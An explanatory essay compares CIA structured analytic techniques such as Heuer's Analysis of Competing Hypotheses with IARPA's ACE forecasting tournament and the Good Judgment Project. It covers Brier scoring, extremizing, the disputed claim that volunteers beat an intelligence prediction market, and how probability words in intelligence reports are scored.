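# CIA structured analytic techniques compared with IARPA's ACE tournament and the Good Judgment Project

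## Two approaches to better intelligence forecasts

Intelligence analysts judge what foreign governments and armed groups are doing and will do next, usually from incomplete information and sometimes from information an adversary has planted. US agencies have tried two different ways to improve those judgments. The older one trains analysts in structured analytic techniques (SATs), which are written, step-by-step procedures meant to expose assumptions and reduce bias in their reasoning. The newer one asks people for numerical probabilities and scores them against what happens. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, did this on a large scale from 2011 to 2015 in a forecasting tournament, part of its Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) program. The Good Judgment Project (GJP), a university team led by the psychologists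 Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament.

### Where the structured techniques came from

The CIA opened the Sherman Kent School in 2000 and named it after a Yale historian who helped found American intelligence analysis. New CIA analysts take the school's Career Analyst Program, which covers thinking, writing and briefing, with segments on analytic tools, deception and warning. The program lasted 26 weeks when the school opened. In the CIA's *Future of Analysis*, a former dean ranks the school among the most consequential investments the agency ever made in analysis.

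Much of what the school teaches as SATs goes back to Richards Heuer, who spent 24 years in CIA operations before moving to the analytic side in 1975. Heuer's thinking was prompted by the case of Yuri Nosenko, a KGB defector whom some CIA officers took for a Soviet plant. In the CIA's *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)*, former CIA analyst James Bruce recounts that Heuer found the long case against Nosenko persuasive, then read the rebuttal and found it more so. Heuer concluded that both sides had picked the evidence that suited them, like lawyers writing briefs, and that the remedy had to start from how the mind handles evidence.

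Heuer turned to cognitive psychology. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles written for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. Heuer's central complaint is that analysts pick the answer that looks right and check only whether the evidence supports it. Often it does, but it also supports two or three other answers that nobody checked.

The agencies adopted structured analytic techniques (SATs) in earnest only after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Congress responded to these failures with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, and writers often state that this law made SATs compulsory. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, which evaluates twelve of the techniques, makes this claim.

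The text of the Act is looser than that. Section 1017 requires the Director of National Intelligence to ensure that agencies conduct "alternative analysis" of their conclusions "as appropriate", and describes this as red-team analysis, in which people challenge a conclusion or think like the adversary. Section 1019 requires the Director to assign someone to ensure that finished reports are timely, objective and up to "the standards of proper analytic tradecraft". Reviewers are to examine a report's sourcing, how it expresses uncertainty, whether it separates evidence from assumption, and its use of alternative analysis "where appropriate". Neither section mentions structured analytic techniques or requires anyone to check whether the judgments came true.

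The phrase "as appropriate" leaves the agencies to choose both the method and when to use it. The stronger reading is understandable, though, because Fishbein and Treverton, in a paper from the CIA's Kent Center, used "alternative analysis" to mean structured techniques that challenge assumptions, and the CIA's handbook includes red-team analysis among its techniques.

The handbook is the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, which the companion volume, the Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), credits to the Sherman Kent School. It has three families of techniques:

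- Diagnostic techniques lay out assumptions and arguments so that other people can inspect them. Examples are the key assumptions check and lists of indicators to watch.
- Contrarian techniques attack the prevailing view. A devil's advocate argues against it, or a "what if?" exercise supposes that an unlikely event has happened and works back to how.
- Imaginative techniques, such as brainstorming and alternative futures, look for possibilities that nobody has raised.

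*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND Corporation study by Artner, Girven and Bruce, lists the biases that these techniques target. Confirmation bias is the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. Mirror imaging means assuming that foreign leaders would act as one's own would. Anchoring keeps later judgments too close to the first important piece of information, and groupthink discourages dissent.

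### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, worked through

Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is the best known diagnostic technique. Analysts use a matrix to compare the evidence with several hypotheses, and favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* divides ACH into eight steps, and a made-up case shows how they work.

Suppose country A has moved 60,000 soldiers to its border with country B. Step 1 is to list the hypotheses, here an exercise (H1) and an invasion (H2). A real team would add others, such as a show of force to win concessions. Step 2 is to list the evidence, in which Heuer includes the analyst's own assumptions and things that should be visible but are not. In step 3, the analyst builds the matrix and works across each row, asking whether that item of evidence fits each hypothesis.

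| Evidence | H1: exercise | H2: invasion |
|---|---|---|
| E1. A's government announces an exercise | consistent | consistent |
| E2. Field hospitals at the border stock up on blood | inconsistent | consistent |
| E3. The troops stay two weeks past the announced end date | inconsistent | consistent |
| Count of inconsistent items | 2 | 0 |

E1 is consistent with both hypotheses, because a government planning a surprise attack would announce an exercise too. In Heuer's term, it has no diagnostic value, like a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not with what. In step 4, the analyst moves such items to a separate list and reconsiders the wording of the hypotheses.

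In step 5, the analyst works down the columns and counts the evidence against each hypothesis. The "consistent" marks matter much less, since anyone can list many facts that fit a favourite theory. Invasion has nothing against it and exercise has two items, so invasion comes first. In step 6, the analyst checks what the result depends on. If E2 came from one informant whom A might be feeding false information, the analyst can remove it, and invasion still comes first because exercise has one item against it. The last two steps are to report on all the hypotheses, including the less likely ones, and to name future events that would change the conclusion, such as tanks going home by rail.

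The analyst ends up with the hypotheses in order of likelihood. Heuer calls the count "only a rough ranking", says that the analyst, not the matrix, must decide, and notes that "probably true" could mean anything from 55 to 85 percent.

Turning the ranking into a probability first requires estimating how likely each item of evidence would be if each hypothesis were true, which Heuer suggests as an optional refinement. If an invading army would stock blood with probability 0.9 and an exercising one with probability 0.2, that item favours invasion by a factor of 4.5. If the probabilities for overstaying are 0.9 and 0.3, that item favours invasion by a factor of 3. E1 favours neither hypothesis. If the items are independent of one another under each hypothesis, the evidence as a whole favours invasion by a factor of 4.5 × 3 = 13.5.

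The analyst must then multiply that factor by the odds of invasion before this evidence came in. If one such build-up in fifty had ended in war, the starting odds were 1 to 49, and the evidence raises them to 13.5 to 49, a probability of about 22%. If invasion and exercise had seemed equally likely at the outset, the probability would be 93%. The matrix is the same in both cases, so ACH ranks exercise last even in the first case, where it is still much more likely than invasion.

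The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) makes this objection more generally, saying that ACH gives no weight to how plausible a hypothesis was to begin with. Heuer does let analysts enter background knowledge as evidence, so A's record of peaceful exercises could have its own row. But that row would count as only one more mark, and invasion would still lead by two to one unless the analyst overrode the count.

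### The ACE tournament

ACE let competitors choose their own reasoning methods but required answers in a fixed form. On its program page, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, IARPA says the goal was to make intelligence forecasts more accurate, precise and timely by finding better ways to elicit, weight and combine many people's judgments. Accounts differ on how many teams took part, but IARPA's page lists five prime contractors: Applied Research Associates, Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, George Mason University, Jacobs Strategic Solutions Group, and the University of California, Berkeley. GJP was the Berkeley team, which also drew on the University of Pennsylvania.

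A federal case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, describes how the tournament worked. The teams recruited thousands of participants, who answered about 100 questions a year. Every day each team sent its forecasts to an independent evaluator, who scored them once the outcomes were known. The teams competed with one another and against a benchmark, which was the simple average of a group of forecasters' predictions. IARPA wanted an improvement of more than 50 percent over the state of the art.

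Scoring of this kind needs questions that have a definite answer. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, and that forecasters who seem to be wrong can always claim that the event nearly happened or is still on its way. A resolvable question prevents these excuses by specifying the event, the deadline and the evidence that will settle it. "Will Brent crude close above $120 a barrel on any trading day before 1 January?" meets this standard, while "Is the oil market becoming unstable?" does not. ACE's topics included Brent prices, clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. Questions about clashes need careful wording, because someone has to decide in advance whether a collision between two patrol boats counts.

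A prediction market is one of two common ways to collect a crowd's probabilities. Traders buy shares that each pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A trader who thinks the event is 80% likely expects to profit by buying at 70 cents, and that buying pushes the price up, so the price serves as the market's probability. US agencies ran a play-money version, the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM), on a classified network.

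In a prediction poll, people state their probabilities directly instead of trading, and a formula combines them, perhaps giving more weight to those with a good record. The formula may also extremize the combined probability, which means moving it closer to 0 or 1, on the theory that each forecaster has only part of the information and is therefore too cautious. In the federal case study's example, an average of 70% becomes 90%. The case study also reports that polls do better than markets when the new formulas combine the forecasts, whereas Tetlock and colleagues had found the two about equally helpful.

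### Scoring a forecast

ACE used the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

That is the version Tetlock and colleagues describe, and it runs from 0 to 1. Another version adds the squared gaps for both answers, "yes" and "no". A 70% forecast for "yes" is also a 30% forecast for "no", so if the event happens, the score is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. For yes-or-no questions, this score is always double the first, so it runs from 0 to 2.

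| Forecast and outcome | 0-to-1 scale | 0-to-2 scale |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, event happens | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 70%, event does not happen | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 50%, either outcome | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A score of 0.25 is therefore fairly good on one scale, but on the other it is what a forecaster would get by always answering 50 percent. Researchers use both scales, so anyone comparing two published scores has to check which scale each one uses.

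Scores on different questions are not comparable even after conversion to the same scale. Someone who gives a 2% chance to each of several coups that never happen will score close to zero without any special insight, while even the best forecaster of fair coin tosses can do no better than 0.25. Two groups' scores can be meaningfully compared only if both groups answered the same questions at about the same time, since most questions get easier as the deadline approaches.

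Squaring the error rewards honest forecasts. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming certainty would worsen the expected score to 0.30, and forecasting 50% would worsen it to 0.25. Because ACE averaged scores over time, it also rewarded being right early. If an event happens after a forecaster has put it at 40% for sixty days and 90% for the last forty, the forecaster's average score is 0.22, whereas the final forecasts alone would score 0.01.

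Calibration is a separate measure, which shows how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who says 70% on a hundred occasions is well calibrated at that level if about seventy of the events occur. Well-calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. If ten of twenty questions turn out "yes", a forecaster who answers 50% to all of them has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.25. Another forecaster answers 90% to ten of the questions, of which nine turn out "yes", and 10% to the other ten, of which one does. That forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has a better score of 0.09, because the forecasts separate what will happen from what will not.

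### Process and result

SATs regulate how analysts reason, while a tournament scores what they predict. Heuer wrote that ACH guarantees "an appropriate process of analysis" but that no procedure can guarantee a correct answer. ACE's evaluator received only numbers, so a carefully argued 70% and an idle guess of 70% earned the same score. Tournaments also can't score some of the work analysts do. The question of whether Nosenko was a genuine defector, for example, was not a forecast with a deadline. Artner and colleagues also note that agencies write scenarios to lay out several possible futures rather than to predict one.

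An analyst can fill in a matrix and then state a probability for someone to score, which would be one way to find out whether the matrix helped. When the RAND researchers interviewed managers, analysts and methodologists in 2014, they found no agency that routinely measured how structured analytic techniques affected the quality of its analysis. The agencies' own reviews of finished reports did not try to assess accuracy.

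## Did the Good Judgment Project beat analysts with classified information?

Unlike the agencies' finished reports, the ICPM, a prediction market for intelligence personnel, produced numerical forecasts that researchers could score and compare with those of GJP's volunteers. One study found that GJP's most accurate formula for combining forecasts beat the ICPM by about 30%. When both groups traded in markets, the gap was only about 10%, which could have been chance. The often-repeated claim that the volunteers won by 30% without seeing classified information fits only the first comparison.

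### GJP's lead over the other teams

Nobody in this dispute questions that GJP won ACE. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* cites margins of 60% in the first year and 78% in the second over the official control group, both above IARPA's 50% target. Luis Enrique Urtubey De Césaris and Marc Koehler (2022), executives at Good Judgment, the company that grew out of GJP, put GJP's lead over the four rival teams at 35% to 72%.

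A Good Judgment web page reproduced by Longterm Wiki attributes the same 35% to 72% margins to superforecasters alone, roughly the top 2% of GJP's forecasters. According to the page, IARPA ended the competition early and kept only GJP for the last two years, so the margins over rivals must come from the first two years.

GJP trained its forecasters in probability, put many of them in teams, and worked hard on the formula that combined their answers. Its most accurate formula in the third year was called All Surveys Logit. "Survey" was GJP's word for a prediction poll, and a logit is the logarithm of the odds. According to a definition quoted in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), by the consultancy Arb Research, the formula took the latest forecasts from selected poll participants and weighted each one by the person's past accuracy, expertise and results on psychological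 tests. It then extremized the combined probability.

Suppose a forecaster with a strong record says 80% and one with a weak record says 40%. If the first counts three times as much as the second, their weighted average is 70%. One common way to extremize is to raise the odds to a power. With an exponent of 2, a probability of 70%, or odds of 7 to 3, becomes odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%. An exponent of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged. The federal case study's example, in which 70% becomes 90%, needs an exponent of about 2.6.

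Whether extremizing is justified depends on how much information the forecasters share. Suppose two people both start at 50%, and each finds a different clue that favours the event by 7 to 3, so each says 70%. Someone with both clues would multiply the two ratios and get 49 to 9, or about 84%, which is the extremized figure. But if both had read the same newspaper article, there would be only one clue and 70% would be right. GJP therefore had to tune the exponent to past results. In this example, moving from 70% to 84% improves the expected Brier score only if such events happen more than about 77% of the time.

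### The market on the classified network

The ICPM had no such formula. IARPA and an office under the Director of National Intelligence launched it in 2010, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022). It used play money to avoid conflicts of interest. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts, or 44 each on average. Those totals come from a 2018 presentation, so they cover several years and do not show how active the market was in the year of the study.

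Traders dealt with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, so they did not need to find someone to take the other side of a bet. The more a trader staked, the further the price moved. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb, describes this as weighting analysts by their current confidence, whereas GJP weighted people by past performance. A market also weights people by past performance in the long run, since good traders accumulate points, but only if enough people trade often enough. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a 2021 white paper on government forecasting, pointed out in the discussion under Arb's review that this is hard to achieve on a classified network, where few people can take part.

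### Where the 30% came from

The claim that the project's top forecasters beat intelligence analysts reached the public through David Ignatius's Washington Post column *More Chatter Than Needed* (1 November 2013), which criticised the scale of the National Security Agency's electronic surveillance. Ignatius used the tournament to argue that more data does not guarantee better judgment. Citing an unnamed participant in the project, he wrote that the top forecasters had done "about 30 percent better than the average" for intelligence agencies' own analysts, who had access to intercepted messages and other secrets.

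Ignatius did not give the number of questions or the scoring method. Read literally, his sentence also compares the best volunteers with the average for analysts, and the best volunteers would probably score higher even if the two groups were equally good.

Ruhl says that someone had leaked information about ACE to Ignatius and that the intelligence agencies never denied the claim. AI Impacts quotes someone from GJP who also put the project's lead over the classified market at "25 or 30 percent" and added that superforecasters were beating GJP's own market by about the same margin. If both margins are right, GJP's ordinary traders and the ICPM's traders were about equally accurate, as the main study also found.

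### The study by Goldstein and colleagues

That study is *Assessing the Accuracy of Geopolitical Forecasts from the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prediction Market*, an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, Hartman, Comstock and Baumgarten. According to Ruhl, it belongs to a case study by MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. IARPA's biography *Dr. Seth Goldstein* (2019) lists Goldstein as a program manager who co-managed the market. IARPA had also funded GJP.

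The researchers compared forecasts on 139 questions from ACE's third year, which ran from August 2013 to May 2014. They scored the forecasts as ACE did, averaging the daily Brier scores on each question and then averaging across questions. Arb reports that the ICPM scored about 0.23 and All Surveys Logit about 0.15, which is 34.7% lower before rounding.

"34.7% more accurate" means that GJP's Brier score was 34.7% lower, not that it got a third more questions right. On the 0-to-2 version of the Brier score, a forecaster who always put 66% on the answer that turned out to be correct would score 0.23, and one who always put 73% on it would score 0.15. On the 0-to-1 version, the equivalents are 52% and 61%. The percentage gap between the scores is the same on both scales.

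Goldstein and colleagues also looked at GJP's own prediction market and a simple average of its forecasters. Arb reports that GJP's market did about as well as the ICPM, while the average did notably worse. Leech and Yagudin later estimated the volunteers' like-for-like advantage at 10%, which was not statistically significant.

| How the forecasts were combined | GJP volunteers | Intelligence personnel |
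|---|---|---|
| Simple average | Notably worse than the ICPM | No data |
| Prediction market | About 10% better than the ICPM, not significant | 0.23 (the ICPM) |
| All Surveys Logit | 0.15 | No data |

The headline figure compares the bottom left cell with the middle right one, so both the people and the method differ. The bottom right cell would settle the question, but it is empty because nobody knows how intelligence personnel would have scored if GJP's formula had combined their forecasts.

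Tim Oliver, a commenter on Arb's review, lists several explanations that Goldstein and colleagues considered. One is that GJP paid its forecasters, with a $150 gift card for a year's work. Another is the "secrecy heuristic", people's tendency to trust information more because it is secret, which might have led analysts to give intercepts too much weight. A third is the formula. Oliver correctly objected that nobody had separated these effects. But GJP's own traders barely beat the ICPM, even though they presumably got gift cards too and had no secrets to overrate. The formula is therefore the most likely source of most of the gap.

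### Arb's criticisms and Good Judgment's reply

Arb made the same argument about comparing a poll with a market, and added that Goldstein and colleagues had picked All Surveys Logit afterwards because it was GJP's most accurate method on these questions. Yagudin mentions twenty candidate algorithms. The best of twenty will usually look better than it is, since some of its lead is luck. Goldstein and colleagues' answer was that several other GJP methods came within 2% of the winner. If so, choosing one of those instead would have barely changed the gap of nearly 35%.

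The study also had no group made up only of superforecasters. All Surveys Logit drew on a pool of thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. Arb first wrote that superforecasters beat the intelligence community, but corrected this after Oliver objected and Good Judgment confirmed the point.

Mellers, Tetlock and others who had worked on GJP made the same error as Arb in a 2017 paper, citing Goldstein and colleagues for the claim that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by roughly 30% on the same questions. The winning forecasts in that study came from a mixed pool, not superforecasters alone, and the study compared them with a market's prices, not individual analysts' forecasts. Samotin and colleagues describe the groups more carefully, writing only that ACE's forecasts were more accurate than the ICPM's. But they cite the opening pages of *Superforecasting*,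 Tetlock's popular book with Dan Gardner, instead of the study.

Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler conceded much of this in their reply. They acknowledged that imprecise wording on Good Judgment's website had added to the confusion, and that the company had no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. They stood by the 34.7% figure as a comparison between GJP's best methods and the ICPM.

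They also showed that Ignatius could hardly have been reporting this result, because fewer than 20% of the 139 questions (at most 27) had closed when his column appeared. They suggested that he might have seen figures from the second year, when superforecasters had worked on more than 100 questions, but they did not know. The "30%" and the 34.7% therefore probably describe different comparisons, and only the method behind the 34.7% is known. Citing the 2015 study as the source of the 2013 claim makes the claim look better documented than it is.

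GJP ran a market for superforecasters in the fourth year. Good Judgment's chief data scientist compared it with All Surveys Logit on the same questions and found no statistically significant difference. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler set this beside the year-three result, in which All Surveys Logit beat the ICPM, and call it the closest comparison the available data allow. The comparison is suggestive, but the two results come from different years and questions, and the lack of a significant difference in year four does not prove that All Surveys Logit and the superforecasters' market were equally accurate.

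Still, the fourth-year result complicates Arb's explanation. A market of superforecasters kept up with the best formula, so markets don't necessarily do badly. The formula gave more weight to people with good records and the superforecasters' market admitted only them, whereas the ICPM was open to anyone with access. This suggests that the agencies could have closed much of the gap by finding out which of their own people were good at forecasting.

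Outsiders cannot easily check any of this because the ICPM's data, unlike GJP's public data, are largely classified. Even Good Judgment does not know which 139 of that year's 161 ACE questions also ran on the ICPM.

### A scoring rule that rewards exaggeration

A footnote in Arb's review describes a more technical problem with averaging daily scores on questions that can close early. Sempere and Lawsen had analysed this problem in 2021. A question such as "Will there be a coup by 1 June?" closes as soon as there is a coup, so the average covers fewer days and each day's forecast counts for more.

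As an extreme case, suppose a question about a coup runs for 100 days, and everyone knows that the army will either stage the coup tonight, with a probability of 20%, or not at all. The honest forecast is 20% today and, if nothing happens, 0% from tomorrow. If the coup takes place, the question closes after one day, so today's forecast determines the whole score. Otherwise, today's forecast determines only one of the 100 daily scores, and the other 99 are perfect.

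A forecaster who honestly says 20% today can expect an average score of 0.128 on the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better. One who exaggerates to 96% can expect about 0.008. Exaggerating makes the score almost no worse when there is no coup and much better when there is one. Real questions are less lopsided, but forecasters have the same incentive to exaggerate whenever an event could close a question early.

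GJP's poll participants earned their rewards under this rule, so they had a reason to inflate their forecasts. Traders in the two markets did not, because they earned points from their trades. The comparison may therefore have made the poll look better than it was. Arb does not estimate by how much, and two facts suggest that this advantage may not explain the result. GJP's simple average had the same advantage and still did worse than the ICPM. Extremizing also lowers any forecast below 50%, which is the opposite of what the rule rewards.

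### What the result means for secrets and expertise

The ICPM, whose traders had access to classified information, did about as well as a market without that access. This suggests that classified information gave the ICPM's traders little or no overall advantage on these questions. In Ignatius's column, Tetlock said one reason may be that too much information can overwhelm analysts and make their forecasts worse.

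But the comparison covered only questions that IARPA could show to thousands of volunteers without security clearances. This excluded any question whose wording would reveal a secret, and classified information may help most on those questions. Traders with accounts on a classified network also hadn't necessarily read anything relevant. For example, someone who follows Chinese naval movements may know no more about an election in Zimbabwe than a newspaper reader does.

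Secret information does seem to have helped in predicting the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Leech and Yagudin note that US intelligence called the risk of invasion "notable" in early December 2021 and later "very high". Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did not put the probability above 50% until mid-February 2022. On 18 February, six days before the invasion, forecasters gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv. This is one case, which Leech and Yagudin chose knowing how it turned out, and "notable" is not a numerical probability, so it can't be given a Brier score. But the case does show why an average over 139 questions is a poor guide to how much an intercept helps on the one question it concerns.

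The study is weaker evidence about expertise. ICPM users chose which questions to answer, and Ruhl points out that nobody knows whether they kept to their own subjects. Some may have treated the market as a break from work. One official told Samotin and colleagues that it had seemed to be for "people who were bored in the IC who did not have an actual job". If many users were like that, the ICPM's results would understate what specialists can do. However, Mandel (2019) observes in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market...* that users had volunteered and received feedback on their accuracy, which most analysts do not get. That could make them better forecasters than their colleagues.

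The two crowds also overlapped, at least later on. In an interview with Koehler, a former Foreign Service officer who co-wrote Good Judgment's reply, the hosts of the podcast NonProphets (2019) said he had been the top forecaster on the ICPM and on GJP's superforecaster market at the same time.

The comparison offers almost no evidence for or against structured analytic techniques. Analysts who had learned ACH may have used it before they traded, or they may have relied on intuition. One official whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed complained that neither the ICPM nor ACE systematically brought together the reasoning behind the forecasts.

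## Scoring the forecasts in written intelligence reports

Traders on the ICPM expressed their forecasts as prices, but intelligence analysts mostly write theirs in words. To score a report, someone has to decide what probability a phrase such as "a serious possibility" stands for. When researchers did this for 41 US reports, the reports scored as less accurate than the ICPM, though it is unclear whether the analysts judged badly or the people assigning the probabilities misread them. A Canadian division whose analysts attached numbers to their own forecasts did much better, but on different questions.

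### Kent's odds table and the official scale

In March 1951, US analysts wrote in a National Intelligence Estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw the wording, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked what odds the board had in mind. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, and the official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members, who had agreed on the phrase, and their figures ran from 20% to 80%.

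*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes a more damaging misunderstanding. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were good.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the meaning of such words. They first picked eleven phrases and looked for a number to match each one, but decided that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers and settled on five phrases. "Almost certain" meant 87% to 99%, "probable" 63% to 87%, "chances about even" 40% to 60%, "probably not" 20% to 40%, and "almost certainly not" 2% to 12%. No phrase covered a 15% chance. Kent reserved "possible" for events to which nobody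 could attach odds, which ruled out "serious possibility".

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought this gave language a false precision. They also argued that many readers would miss the exact meaning however carefully analysts chose their words. Kent conceded that they had a point and gave up hope of printing the table in every estimate. In a companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other expressions.

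The Office of the Director of National Intelligence now gives US intelligence agencies an official scale for likelihood in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts who express a likelihood must use one of two sets of seven terms.

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
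| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Later amendments to the directive dealt with annual training and the ombuds who handles complaints about analysis, but did not change the scale. The directive also forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. Confidence describes how good the basis for a judgment is, so an analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

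Analysts do not always follow the scale. A former analyst who had written and edited thousands of assessments recalled in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework. Friedman and colleagues cite the 2017 intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the US presidential election, which included a guide to probability terms but used none of them in its key judgments. Instead, the CIA and FBI expressed "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency expressed "moderate confidence".

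### Forty-one reports against the market

*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared forecasts in US intelligence reports with the ICPM's forecasts on the same questions. The 41 reports, published between October 2012 and May 2014, gave the consensus of leading analysts from several agencies. The reports yielded 99 usable questions.

Seventy-one of the questions had to be more precise than the reports, while the other 28 kept the reports' looser language. In the researchers' made-up example of a more precise question, analysts warn in a report of a rising risk of "widespread internal violence" in a country and write that they "cannot rule out" a clash between two groups. The matching question is whether, before a set date, a clash will kill at least 100 people within a week.

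The readers were five experienced analysts who had not written the reports. For each question, a reader first gave a personal forecast, then read the report and gave an imputed probability, the number its wording seemed to imply. The reader next estimated what the report implied in light of events since its publication, and finally gave an updated personal forecast. Because the readers had other duties, each question had at most four readers, and 16 had only one. Stastny and Lehner compared each imputed probability with the ICPM's price on the day the reader submitted it.

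They measured accuracy mainly by absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome. The average error was 0.416 for the reports and 0.302 for the market, which means the reports gave an average probability of about 58% to what actually happened, and the market gave about 70%. The gap was slightly larger on the loosely worded questions, so the added precision of the other questions does not explain the gap.

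Neither set of forecasts was well calibrated:

| Forecast | Reports: events that happened | ICPM: events that happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 4 of 19 | 1 of 33 |
| 20–40% | 1 of 29 | 4 of 35 |
| 40–60% | 2 of 22 | 3 of 10 |
| 60–80% | 8 of 24 | 4 of 15 |
| 80–100% | 3 of 5 | 6 of 6 |

Only 18 of the 99 events happened, and both the reports and the market generally overestimated the chances. Answering 18% to every question would have produced an average error of about 0.30, the same as the market's. Nobody could have known that figure in advance, but the comparison shows that the market's winning score was modest. The market was still better than the reports at telling likely events from unlikely ones. In the reports, events given a chance below 20% happened more often than those given between 20% and 60%.

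Stastny and Lehner suspect that the questions were unusually hard. An earlier study led by Lehner also imputed probabilities from unclassified reports and found much better calibration, so the method does not always produce poor calibration.

### Did the market just have newer information?

The ICPM's prices changed daily, whereas a report did not change after publication. The researchers usually posted the questions at least a month later, so traders could have been using news that came out after the report. Stastny and Lehner tested this possibility in two ways.

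The market's lead shrank as the delay between publication and posting grew, from 0.170 for delays of 10 to 35 days to 0.017 for delays of more than 50 days. If news explained the lead, the lead should have grown with the delay. The second test used the readers' estimates of what the reports implied in light of later events. Using these estimates reduced the average error to 0.394 and closed only about a fifth of the gap.

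The tests make it unlikely that newer information explains the whole gap, but they do not rule it out. Questions with long delays may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to news. The traders together may also have known more than any one reader, as the researchers acknowledge.

The readers also disagreed widely about the probabilities the reports implied. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, their estimates differed by at least 50 percentage points, as when one reader takes a report to mean 20% and another 70%. These were experienced analysts reading some of the agencies' best work, and they disagreed almost as widely as Kent's board had in 1951. All the reports predate the 2015 directive, so the study does not show whether the directive's scale would have helped.

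### Mandel's objection and the reply

Mandel, reanalysing the data in 2019, doubted that the readers had measured the reports at all. They had stated their own forecasts just before imputing the reports', and people find it hard to set aside a number they have just produced. The two sets of numbers had a correlation of 0.52. Mandel also calculated Brier scores, here on the 0-to-1 scale:

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
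|---|---|
| ICPM | 0.188 |
| Readers' own, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Imputed from the report | 0.252 |
| Imputed, allowing for later events | 0.238 |
| Readers' own, after reading the report | 0.150 |

The readers' own first forecasts were about as accurate as the market, although each reader worked alone. Their updated forecasts were more accurate than the market's, but the difference was not statistically significant. The imputed forecasts did no better than answering 50% every time, which would score 0.25. Mandel concluded that the study had in effect compared the ICPM with five analysts outside the market, and made their task harder by asking them to guess what a report meant.

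In *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, Lehner and Stastny (2019) answered the point about correlation with an analogy. Suppose someone guesses Toronto's average temperature for each month, then copies down the forecasts from a weather website. The two lists will match closely because summers are warm, even though the guesses didn't influence the copying. Forecasts of the same events will likewise tend to agree.

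To allow for this, they correlated each reader's imputed probabilities with the other readers' personal forecasts, which could not have influenced them. The correlation averaged 0.26, compared with 0.43 when both numbers came from the same reader. The difference between the squares of these correlations suggests that personal views accounted for roughly 12% of the variation in imputed probabilities.

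This is a good answer to the concern raised by the correlation of 0.52. The readers' personal views also probably don't explain the reports' poor score, because the readers' own forecasts were more accurate than the imputed ones. If their views influenced the imputed forecasts, they probably made the reports look better than they were.

Lehner and Stastny also said that they had scored the reports as readers understood them, not as the authors meant them. If readers misunderstood, that would help explain the poor forecasts and would not invalidate the result. This is reasonable, since policymakers also have only the text. But the study cannot show how well the authors themselves forecast, because nobody asked them for numbers.

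The reply still credits the market's lead partly to the wisdom of crowds, without explaining why readers working alone did about as well. The study still supports a narrower finding, that the forecasts these readers inferred from the reports were less accurate than the market's on the same day. Even that finding rests on five readers whose accuracy varied widely, with average Brier scores from 0.145 to 0.362. Mandel proposed a cleaner test in which analysts would answer the ICPM's questions directly, some using the directive's seven terms and others using numbers.

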